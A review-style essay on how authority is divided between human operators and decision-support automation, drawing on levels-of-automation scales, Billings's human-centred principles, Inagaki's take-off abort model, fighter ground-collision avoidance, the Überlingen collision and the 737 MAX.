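# Static and dynamic allocation of authority between human operators and decision-support systems

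## What it means to divide authority between a person and a machine

When a person and a machine work on the same decisions, someone has to settle which of them has the final say, and whether that stays fixed or changes during the work. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, took up the question around 1950 for air traffic control. It has since come up in cockpits, nuclear control rooms and hospitals, and most recently with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The machine in these cases is a decision-support system, which analyses a situation, proposes decisions, and may or may not have permission to execute them.

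Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft on the screen, at the same altitude, on paths that will cross in a few minutes, and a computer is tracking both. In one arrangement, the computer shows only their positions, and the controller has to notice the conflict and choose a turn. In a second, the computer proposes a turn for one of the aircraft, but the controller must order it. In a third, the computer proposes a turn and starts a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, then sends the turn to the aircraft unless the controller has vetoed it. In a fourth, the computer sends the turn immediately and reports it to the controller afterwards.

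The last three versions can use the same calculation and produce the same turn. The practical difference is what happens if the controller does nothing. If the computer only shows positions or proposes a turn, the aircraft keep converging, whereas in the versions with a countdown or a report afterwards, one of them turns.

### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Authority is the right to make a decision or to overrule one. Ability is having the means to see what is going on, pick a suitable action and carry it out. These means include resources such as time, so a skilled controller with only two seconds to act may have very little ability. Control means influencing events, which requires ability, authority and action. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. Employers, laws and manuals assign it in advance, and courts or investigators judge it afterwards. A machine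 can have ability, authority and control, but responsibility stays with people, whether the operator or those who designed, bought or approved the machine.

In the countdown arrangement, the computer has authority to turn the aircraft after thirty seconds, and the controller has authority to stop it. A controller who spends those thirty seconds talking to a third aircraft still has the right to veto the turn but is not able to use it. If the turn is a bad one and the inquiry holds the controller responsible, it is punishing someone for something they had no real chance to affect.

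A sensible rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, and nobody, human or machine, should have more authority than ability. The most extreme violation is when a machine does the entire job while a person keeps all the responsibility. Milder versions are common. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, and called it the "classic" approach to leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A person who has been watching a machine run smoothly is least likely to be ready for those conditions.

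Designers sometimes knowingly leave a person with more authority than the person is able to use well. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, let the automation take over when an emergency left the driver too little time to react, but the driver kept the right to override it. The designers knew that the driver's ability was reduced in such an emergency, and they kept the override because the law of the time required one.

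Trouble also comes from mistaken beliefs about who is in control. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers. In the opposite error, both steer at once, which is unpleasant but usually easier to recover from. To guard against the first, more dangerous error, HAVEit's automation kept control until it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with pressure on the wheel or a pedal. If it did not detect them in time, the vehicle brought itself to a safe stop.

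### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known way of describing how much a machine may do is a scale of levels of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from the human doing everything to the machine acting without informing anyone. The table paraphrases a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, and its right-hand column applies the test from the aircraft example.

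| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless the person vetoes | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The machine acts |
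| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects to | The machine acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The machine acts |

The controller's four arrangements sit at levels 1, 4, 6 and 7. Airliners carry a real device for the same problem, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. When a mid-air collision threatens and nobody has manoeuvred, it issues an instruction, such as to climb, which the pilots should start to follow within five seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, still put it at level 4. The device he described could not move the aircraft, and pilots could disregard an alert if they were certain it was wrong.

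The most important boundary for authority is between levels 5 and 6. In Inagaki's reading of the scale, the human remains the final authority up to level 5. From level 6 the machine may act without consent, which violates the principle of human-centred automation that the operator should have final authority. Levels 7 to 9 differ from one another only in what the person is told afterwards.

Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019) read the scale differently in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*. For each of the ten levels, they asked who does the work, who has authority and who has responsibility. They gave the machine most of the authority already at level 5, where the person can take it back by rejecting the suggestion, and all of the responsibility from level 7 upwards. Some of the difference comes from how they use the word "responsibility".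 They use it to identify which actor was at the root of an unwanted outcome, and a machine can cause an accident without being answerable for it.

Level 5 is also disputed. At that level the machine acts only with a person's approval, so an inattentive person blocks every action. By that test, the person still has the final say. But the machine frames the choice and carries out the action, so the person can only answer yes or no. If the answer is nearly always yes, Bouzekri and her co-authors' reading may describe daily work better than the formal one.

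A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. It separates four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and acting on it. For the converging aircraft, radar acquires the positions, a program works out where the paths cross, a person or a machine chooses the turn, and a person or a machine makes it.

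A committee of the US National Research Council used this kind of separation when it considered future air traffic control. According to Sheridan, it concluded after much debate that machines could and should do most of the acquiring and analysing of information. Human controllers should keep making the decisions, with an exception for certain aids then in development. Pilots carried out the decisions, and already left most of that work to the autopilot.

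Authority is already involved before the third function. If sensors detect an engine fire during take-off, the warning equipment on some aircraft delays the bell until the aircraft has climbed to a height such as 400 feet, or until perhaps 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots are committed to taking off. There are good reasons to spare the pilots this distraction, but equipment with no authority over the take-off controls what they know about it during the delay.

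### From fixed lists to changing allocations

The first systematic attempt to divide such work was also about aircraft that might meet. In March 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University delivered a report to the US Air Navigation Development Board. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out four possible futures for the human in air traffic control:

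- full automation, with no operators at all
- automatic control with a human monitor
- largely automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions
- control by people with much better displays, computers and communications

They were sceptical of using people to monitor machines. People grow bored and sometimes fall asleep during long stretches of inactivity, and a monitor who has lost track of the traffic can't take over sensibly in an emergency. They suggested the reverse, that in general "machines should monitor humans". Their example was equipment that would prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This would give a machine authority to block a human decision in a narrow, predefined situation. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute the point.

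Most people remember the report for its list of what humans and machines each do better. The psychologists considered humans better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. They added that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and much of the list of human strengths is now out of date.

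In static allocation, designers fix the division of tasks and authority in advance. The simplest rule, which the Fitts list supports, is to give each function to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. The engineer William Rouse later named this rule comparison allocation. He distinguished it from leftover allocation, which automates everything technology can automate and leaves the rest to people, and from economic allocation, which automates a function only where a machine costs less than an operator.

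Inagaki objects that the leftover and economic rules ignore the people involved, who may be unsure which functions are theirs. The comparison rule is at least based on what people are good at. But it requires data on performance in the particular setting, and Sheridan pointed out that such data mostly do not exist. Even good data would give only an average, and the same operator may do a task well in the morning and badly after a long shift.

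A permanent division of authority between pilots and automation would be awkward in ordinary flying. Pilots usually control both the sideways and the vertical path of the aircraft during take-off. In the climb they may leave the vertical path to automation, in the cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take one back. A designer who had to assign each function permanently could automate neither, either one, or both, but none of these four options would be practical.

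In dynamic allocation, the division of authority can change while the system is operating. The idea grew out of a project that Rouse was working on in 1974 at the University of Illinois, sponsored by the US Air Force, to apply artificial intelligence to the cockpit. The investigators at first cared mainly about getting the technology to work, but then they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Comparing their strengths did not settle which should act, since both were competent. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, Rouse recalled the question this raised: "Why should function, tasks, etc. be strictly allocated to only one performer?" If either could do a task acceptably, the choice could depend on the circumstances at the time. Rouse wrote that it was then a small step to varying the kind of help as well.

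A person and a machine can divide a task by sharing control or by trading it. They share control when they work on the same function at the same time. Power steering extends what a driver can do, a lane-keeping system reduces the driver's load, and cruise control splits the job by holding the speed while the driver steers. They trade control when one of them has the whole function for a while and then hands it over, as pilots do with an aircraft's vertical path. Trading requires a handover, which can cause confusion, while sharing requires two sets of inputs that do not conflict. Researchers still dispute which approach deals better with the pitfalls of automation in cars. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses the question in the form of a debate.

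When control can pass between a person and a machine, the authority to decide when it passes must also be assigned. This authority is separate from control itself, and a person can hold either without the other. In adaptive automation, the machine triggers the change in response to signs such as a critical event or an overloaded operator, while in adaptable automation the human triggers it. Inagaki uses "adaptive" more broadly, for any scheme with criteria for reallocating tasks, and considers who applies those criteria one of the most crucial questions in the subject.

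### Five positions and where they part

The main answers to the question of the final say come down to five, and the two converging aircraft can illustrate each of them.

- The human always decides: the computer may warn and recommend a turn, but no aircraft moves without the controller's consent.
- The machine decides in set conditions: the designers specify in advance the emergencies that leave no time to ask, and in those the computer turns the aircraft itself.
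- The machine shifts tasks as conditions change: when traffic builds up and the controller shows signs of overload, the computer takes over some of the conflicts, and it gives them back when things calm down.
- The human delegates: the controller hands this pair of aircraft to the computer together with the goal or strategy to follow, an arrangement that researchers in France tried out with air traffic controllers.
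- Human and machine divide whole cases: the computer settles some conflicts from start to finish and passes the others to the controller untouched, a step known as deferral.

These positions differ on three questions. One is whether changing the allocation during the work gives better results than a well-chosen fixed one. Those who want the human always to decide and those who want the machine to have authority in specified emergencies both favor a fixed rule, even though the second rule passes control to the machine when an emergency occurs. Adaptive automation and delegation make sense only if the benefit of changing the allocation outweighs the trouble of handing over control.

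Another question is who should decide when authority shifts between the person and the machine. An operator may be too busy to ask for help when they need it most, and a computer that helps without being asked may be acting on an incorrect assessment of the situation.

A controller who approves turn after turn worked out by a computer has the right to refuse any of them. The remaining question is whether that right still amounts to authority if the controller hardly ever uses it and may lack the time or knowledge to use it well.

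## The case for leaving every decision to the human

In the strictest fixed arrangement, a machine may warn, calculate and recommend, but a person makes every decision. The machine's authority is limited to level 4 on the ten-level scale, or level 5 if it may carry out a choice the person has approved. Most of the case for this rule comes from aviation, where one wrong decision can kill hundreds of people.

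### Billings's principles

Charles Billings was a flight surgeon who became a human factors researcher at NASA. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) starts from US regulations, under which the captain bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and has almost unlimited authority to go with it. Billings took it as an axiom that the human operator must be in command, and he derived his other principles from that.

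A commander must be actively involved, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that fly it, and needs information to stay involved. Since automation fails, the commander must also be able to monitor it. The automation must therefore be predictable, because a pilot who doesn't know how a system normally behaves won't notice when something is wrong.

The last two principles apply to both the human and the machine. Machines should monitor the human, who makes mistakes too, and each party should know what the others intend. Billings cited a study in which handling an in-flight emergency led to a second problem in about a third of cases, often one involving other aircraft. He thought some of these second problems would not have happened if pilots and controllers had known each other's intentions.

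Shorrock, in a 2024 editorial for the air traffic safety magazine *HindSight*, judged the principles still solid and noted that the first three apply even without automation. *Lessons Lost* (2021), a review of research and accident analyses from commercial aviation, recommends applying the lessons of that period to autonomous aircraft.

Billings also had to explain why an airliner needed a human commander when automation could already do nearly all of the continuous control and most of the other tasks in a flight. He argued that equipment fails in ways nobody has planned for. In 1989 a DC-10 suffered a catastrophic engine failure at Sioux City, and a cargo door failed on a 747. Computers also fail unpredictably, with unpredictable symptoms. Billings thought that people could improvise in such situations and that computers could not, except in narrow and well-understood domains. His comparison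 with the computers of 1991 has dated, but his point about unforeseen failures has held up better, because even a very capable machine can lose its power supply or receive false data.

Billings concluded from this that designers must never let automation put an aircraft, or the traffic as a whole, into a condition that people could not manage if the automation failed. He was wary of giving automation even small, local authority. Some electronic engine controllers of the time automatically cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working, and crews could not lock the function out. He called this potentially "insubordinate".

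Billings's other main argument was that making decisions keeps the operator informed. A pilot who has to choose the next turn needs to know where the aircraft is, but a pilot's attention can drift while watching a machine choose. He traced some accidents, including the upset of a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, at least partly to pilots who had become too remote from what the automation was doing. Monitoring the pilot is only a partial remedy, since a pilot who has decided to do nothing looks exactly like one who has failed to act. Billings wanted designers to give pilots meaningful tasks throughout the flight.

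He drew these conclusions from individual accidents and incident reports, not from accident statistics. Highly automated airliners with two-person crews had been flying for ten years, and accident rates had stayed level or fallen. Individual cases can show how automation goes wrong, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

The ground proximity warning system is better evidence for letting a machine advise but not act. It warns pilots that they are about to hit terrain and leaves them to avoid it. After airliners began to carry it in 1975, accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground declined sharply. Warnings were enough to prevent most of these accidents, though nobody had compared the system with one that pulled up by itself.

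People can also become dependent on advice. Before accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check that they had configured the aircraft for take-off, and the warning systems meant to catch this omission failed to sound. Airlines had introduced such systems as a backup, but after years of reliable service pilots were treating them as the main safeguard.

Billings's principles allow automation to do more than propose actions. He accepted that a captain may delegate nearly all the tactical control of a flight to automation, as long as the captain keeps managing it. Leaving every decision to the human is a stricter rule, which applies his first principle to each decision separately.

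### The argument from responsibility

Sidney Dekker, Billings's former research assistant, later restated the principles for air traffic controllers. According to his *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the worry at the time was free flight, a plan to let aircraft choose their own routes. Its supporters admitted that controllers would miss some conflicts among such irregular paths and would have to rely on automation to find them. Billings objected that everyone would still hold the controller responsible for a collision, and that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something they lack full authority over.

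The French researchers Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard made the related argument that designers can give a machine authority but never responsibility. A computer can instruct an aircraft to turn, but it can't lose its licence or stand trial if the turn is a mistake. So whenever a machine decides, a person answers for a decision they did not make.

The principle that authority should match responsibility is a good reason not to blame a controller who had no chance to intervene, but a weaker reason for having the controller make every decision. The two would also match if the controller were responsible for less and the employer or manufacturer answered for what the machine did. A defender of human authority can reply that the controller can see the current traffic, while the manufacturer wrote the rule years ago and can't. That reply is sensible, but it holds only if the controller is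 likely to catch the machine's mistakes, so the moral argument depends on the practical one about unforeseen failures.

### How a consultation works

Patrick Millot and his colleagues at the University of Valenciennes in France call this arrangement vertical cooperation. *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, by Millot and Vanderhaegen, describes a hierarchy in which the human is on the upper level, makes all the decisions and can ask the support system for advice. *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control*, by Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, states explicitly that the support system can never act on the process itself.

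In horizontal cooperation, the human and the machine are on the same level and both can act. They can work independently as long as their tasks are independent, but someone or something has to allocate the tasks and resolve any interference between them. The same software could serve in either structure, but the structure determines whether it can take over a whole task from the operator or only help the operator think about it.

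With the two converging aircraft from the previous section, a vertical consultation might run like this:

1. The controller notices the aircraft and asks the computer for a solution, or the computer detects the conflict first and raises an alert.
2. The computer proposes a turn for one aircraft and shows how far apart the two would then pass.
3. The controller compares the proposal with their own solution, or at least with what they know about the situation. Perhaps the turn leads into a storm that the computer has no data on.
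4. The controller accepts the turn, changes it or rejects it. Until then both aircraft stay on course.
5. The controller gives the instruction by radio, and the pilot carries it out.

The third step provides most of the protection against a bad proposal. In its fullest form, which Guiost and his co-authors call debative cooperation, both parties work out a solution independently and then compare results. A disagreement alerts the controller that one of them has missed something. But the step takes time and is easy to skip, especially for a controller who has already approved dozens of good proposals that day.

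Comparing may impair performance even when people do it conscientiously. Guiost and colleagues summarise experiments by Endsley and Kaber (1999) that used a control task inspired by air traffic control. Performance was best when the human produced the solutions and the machine carried them out. It was worse when human and machine shared the decision-making than when either decided alone. People coped most easily with a system failure when the level of automation had been fairly low.

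The results support leaving decisions to the human, but they fit poorly with vertical cooperation. That arrangement involves the machine in choosing, where sharing did harm, and keeps it out of execution, where the machine helped. A defender of human authority could instead have the person choose and the machine execute, which still leaves every decision with the person.

### The National Research Council's limit

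In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration asked a panel of experts how far to automate air traffic control. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998), mentioned in the previous section, gives the panel's answer. Its central premise is that controllers must be able to step in when software or the environment causes trouble, and to take over manually if the automation fails.

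The National Research Council panel recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and integrating information. Computers could filter the traffic, calculate the time until two aircraft meet, and indicate how much confidence to place in the data. The limit on automating decisions depended on risk. A machine could decide to hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the consequences are easy to predict. The outcome of an instruction to an aircraft is less certain, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The panel wanted the machine to do no more than suggest one preferred option for decisions with this kind of uncertainty and risk.

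It also advised controllers to carry out such a suggestion manually or by voice. Pressing a single key to send the computer's instruction would be faster, but a controller who has to speak the instruction is more likely to review it.

The panel's reasons concern what happens when the automation fails. People lose some of any skill they stop practising. Automation also allows more traffic, and denser traffic is harder to keep track of. Controllers who are out of practice and less aware of the situation will take longer to respond, and they will have less time to do so because the aircraft are closer together, which reduces the safety margin.

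Much of this argument was prediction. The National Research Council panel acknowledged that nobody knew how quickly controllers' skills decay, and it called for studies of how people respond to rare emergencies. But it had little faith in the reliability figures that might have settled the question in favour of automation. An engineer may calculate that a system has a reliability of 0.997, but the calculation leaves out failures that no analyst imagined, such as the panel's example of a construction worker with a backhoe who cut the power supply to New York's radar approach control.

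The panel did not want to leave every decision to the human. It accepted machines making low-risk decisions, and it did not rule out more automation of risky ones if designers could prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork. In that case, it suggested considering automation that users could adjust to their current needs and workload.

On free flight, however, the panel argued for keeping authority fixed. Under free flight, pilots would have taken over some of the work of keeping aircraft apart, and authority would have moved among pilots, airline dispatchers and controllers. The panel wanted authority to stay consistently and unambiguously on the ground, because flexible authority can cause confusion about who has it. The panel was writing about authority moving between people, but a machine that takes over tasks and hands them back can cause the same confusion.

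### Rouse's objection

William Rouse, whose 1970s project gave rise to dynamic allocation, argued in a 1988 passage quoted by Inagaki that people are likely to need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Rouse concluded that the aid itself would sometimes have to initiate a change in how much it helps.

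A defender of human authority can accept that a machine may start an exchange without having the authority to finish it. The ground proximity warning sounds without instructions from the pilot, and in a vertical consultation the computer can propose a turn when it raises the alert. The controller then has to judge one solution instead of finding one. How much effort this saves depends on the task. It may take only a moment to see that a turn separates two aircraft, but checking it against everything else in the sector could take nearly as long as solving the problem from scratch.

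Operators still have to monitor a machine that has been given more authority. Inagaki notes that computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer is allowed to decide when to take over a task, operators may have to watch it carefully all the time, on top of their original work.

The remaining reply is to limit the work to what people can handle, as Billings's rule for designers requires. Air traffic control already does this in a crisis. According to the panel's first report, published by the National Academies in 1997, when equipment fails, safety depends on the skills of controllers and pilots and on reducing the number of aircraft in the air. Applying the same limit every day would mean handling fewer flights, and much of the pressure to automate came from the wish to handle more.

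All these replies depend on someone having time to consider a proposal and answer it. If an aircraft is two seconds from the ground, or its pilot has lost consciousness, a system that needs a human decision before it can act will do nothing.

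## The case for machine authority when there is no time to ask

An engine failure during take-off leaves the pilots a second or two to decide whether to stop. They have to notice the alert, work out what has happened, judge whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. If they act too late, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Inagaki used this decision to test the principle that a human should always have the final say, and concluded that a machine should have it at certain moments of a take-off.

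### Stopping or continuing a take-off

Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other conditions. It is roughly the highest speed at which the pilots can begin to stop and stay on the runway, and the lowest at which they can lose an engine, continue, and be 35 feet up at the runway's end. The standard rule is to stop if an engine fails below V1 and to continue if it fails at or above V1.

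The rule is simple but leaves the pilot almost no time to think. According to Code7700 (2019), a website for pilots, the reaction time that manufacturers allow comes before V1, so the pilot must have decided by then. Gulfstream, for example, allows 1 to 1.25 seconds. In the website's example, beginning the stop two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet, and the aircraft leaves the runway.

In a paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), Inagaki reported that pilots aborted about one take-off in 3,000 and that about one abort in 1,000 ended in an overrun, or roughly one overrun in three million take-offs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilots had aborted above V1, when the rule was to continue. Continuing, or stopping with the correct technique, could have prevented 80% of the accidents.

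His mathematical model starts when an engine failure warning goes off. It assumes the following:

- The warning may be false.
- Pilots need time to recognise it, decide and act.
- They may believe a false warning or dismiss a correct one. Burst tyres and bird strikes can produce similar symptoms.
- They may hesitate, unable to tell whether the warning is correct.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs, which vary with the situation.

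A pilot who can't tell whether the warning is correct must still either trust it and abort or distrust it and continue. Inagaki compared the expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible outcomes, under three arrangements. In the table, L(machine) is the expected loss if automation decides. L(continue) and L(abort) are the expected losses if a pilot decides and, when in doubt, continues or aborts.

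| When the warning comes | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | L(continue) < L(abort) ≤ L(machine) | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | L(continue) < L(abort), with L(machine) anywhere | Depends on the situation |
| So close to V1 that only a machine could begin to stop in time | L(continue) < L(abort), with L(machine) anywhere | Depends on the situation |
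| Too late even for a machine to begin to stop by V1 | L(machine) < L(continue) < L(abort) | The machine |

Far below V1, there is enough runway left for the pilot to think for a moment, and the pilot may recognise a false alarm that a machine would act on. If the engine fails so soon before V1 that nobody can stop the aircraft safely, the right action is to continue. A pilot may not realise this, because the rule for a failure before V1 is to abort. The machine's role here is to continue the take-off. Inagaki never has it abort at this point, because he thought no pilot would accept a machine that stopped the aircraft while they were trying to take off.

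In every row, a pilot in doubt does better to continue than to abort. Airlines could use that result without giving a machine any authority, by training pilots to be what Inagaki calls "go-minded".

The proof shows that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the machine should always decide. It doesn't supply the probabilities and losses an airline would need to determine when each should have authority on a real runway.

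### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented example, that a warning comes when a machine could still stop in time but a hesitating pilot could not. Five percent of all warnings are false. A needless abort counts as a loss of 10 units, and a prompt abort after a real failure counts as no loss.

A machine that always aborts makes a mistake only when the warning is false, so its average loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

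The pilot recognises four out of five false warnings and continues the take-off. Missing the remaining fifth adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1 to the average loss. The pilot also hesitates over 10% of warnings and then aborts late, with a loss of C each time. If the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up, the pilot's average loss is 0.1 + 0.1C, and the machine does better when C exceeds 4.

More generally, let f be the share of warnings that are false, m the share of those that the pilot misses, K the cost of a needless abort, and h the share of warnings over which the pilot hesitates. The machine is better when

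hC > f(1 − m)K

The left side is the cost of hesitation, and the right side is what the pilot saves by recognising false alarms. If 20% of warnings were false instead of 5%, the machine would be better only when C, the cost of a late abort, was more than 16. If 5% were false but the pilot hesitated over only 1% of warnings, the threshold would be 40. A late abort far below V1 still ends on the runway, so C is small and the pilot should decide. Near V1, a late abort may end in an overrun at high speed, and C could easily exceed all of these thresholds.

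### Would a better display be enough?

Someone who wants to keep the pilot in charge could try to reduce the hesitation. When an "engine failure" warning appears, the pilot has to work out under pressure whether to stop or go, which depends on the plane's speed. A display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. According to Inagaki's model, this would make the pilot as good as the machine once it is too late for either to stop. Slightly earlier, when only the machine could begin to stop in time, which of them should have authority would still depend on the situation.

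In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found experimentally that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the conventional caution. They also argued that such advice is "time-fragile", which may affect how far pilots trust the automation and themselves. During a take-off, a correct "Abort" message can become wrong a second later.

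Inagaki later summarised their experiments as showing that improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between pilot and machine did. This is the most direct evidence against the view that a machine only ever needs to advise. But it comes from experiments, not from airline service, where pilots would also have to deal with the machine's mistakes.

Inagaki, Moray and Makoto Itoh also tested machine authority in a simulated heating plant, an experiment that Inagaki described in the 1998 conference paper. Thirty computer science students had to keep the temperature steady in an apartment complex while dealing with damaged pipes. A leak called for a repair crew, and a complete break called for a shutdown. The computer's messages about which had happened were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. Each student worked in one mode where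 the computer could only warn and suggest, and in another where it could send the crew or shut down the plant without an order.

The students had far more accidents, such as a reservoir running dry or water flooding the floor, when the computer could only advise. With severe faults, the plant also lost less water when the computer could act, even if its messages were unreliable. People did better with small faults, especially when the messages were reliable. Less reliable messages led to more needless shutdowns, and Inagaki concluded that humans should remain in control to avoid them. Professional operators would probably have had fewer accidents than the students when the computer could only advise, so the machine's advantage may be smaller in a real plant.

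Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear emergency that also favoured some machine authority. He and two colleagues modelled the response to a burst tube in a steam generator and compared three arrangements. The expected time was shortest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it. The operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterwards. Requiring the operator's approval was not the best arrangement on either measure.

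### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Ground proximity warnings prevent many crashes, but a crew can respond at once and still crash. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard the warning and began to climb with maximum thrust, but they failed to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that automation could have prevented the crash by retracting the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust. This would be a very limited kind of machine authority. Hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so the machine would be carrying out the pilots' latest decision.

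Fighter pilots may be unable to respond to a warning. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make them lose consciousness, and in cloud they can lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the US Air Force and NASA to prevent these crashes by taking control of the aircraft.

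The system uses a digital map of the terrain and the aircraft's position and performance to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it. In the version Inagaki describes, the computer first warns the pilot to pull up and takes over only if the pilot does not respond.

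The late trigger keeps the system from interfering with the pilot. Air Combat Command's requirements include that it activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a system that triggered earlier would keep interrupting them. Waiting also leaves the pilot in charge for as long as a human response could still help.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Counting saves takes some judgment, because nobody can be sure what the pilot would otherwise have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center considered three incidents with another fighter,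 the F-22, to be saves, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one of them.

In the undisputed incident, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft partly upside down and was diving at about 600 miles per hour. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In one of the disputed incidents, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered unaided. Even if that was a save, it is evidence for a good warning, not for machine authority. The clearest evidence comes from cases in which no display could have helped the pilot in time, such as that of an F-16 student who passed out during a hard manoeuvre and regained consciousness as the system was levelling the aircraft.

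The US Navy has also decided that its Super Hornets need more than the terrain warnings they already give pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy told Congress automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal accidents over two decades. According to Aviation Week, installation will now begin.

A system should be judged by how often it takes over when it shouldn't, as well as by its saves. When the Navy tested a similar system for its older Hornets, one squadron flew 16 missions over flat desert and mountains to check for false warnings and needless recoveries, according to The Defense Post.

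Garmin's Autoland, a civil system, can land a small aircraft when the pilot is unable to. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation, which was successful. This shows the system can work in a real emergency, but one landing is little evidence of how often it would fail.

### Collision advisories and Überlingen

A machine can have authority without being able to move the aircraft. When the collision avoidance devices on two airliners detect a threat, they coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvres.

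On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance devices instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their device, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

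The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the devices, and might also have missed if there had been no devices and the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the controller. The danger came from two sources of instructions and no clear rule about which took priority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow the device even if the controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

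The new rule gave more authority to a device that still needed a pilot to carry out its instructions, though on some newer Airbus models the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre. Inagaki placed the device at level 4, which no longer describes the pilot's freedom to refuse.

Devices sometimes issue unnecessary instructions, though Inagaki notes this is infrequent. Requiring pilots to obey can still make sense, because a needless climb is normally much less harmful than a collision. Obedience also matters more here than it would for a device acting alone, because the two manoeuvres work together safely only if each crew can count on the other to follow instructions.

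### A faulty sensor and a fight for control

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a machine acts on a false reading. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down if a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

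MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. When the pilots brought the nose back up, the software could push it down again, as it did more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

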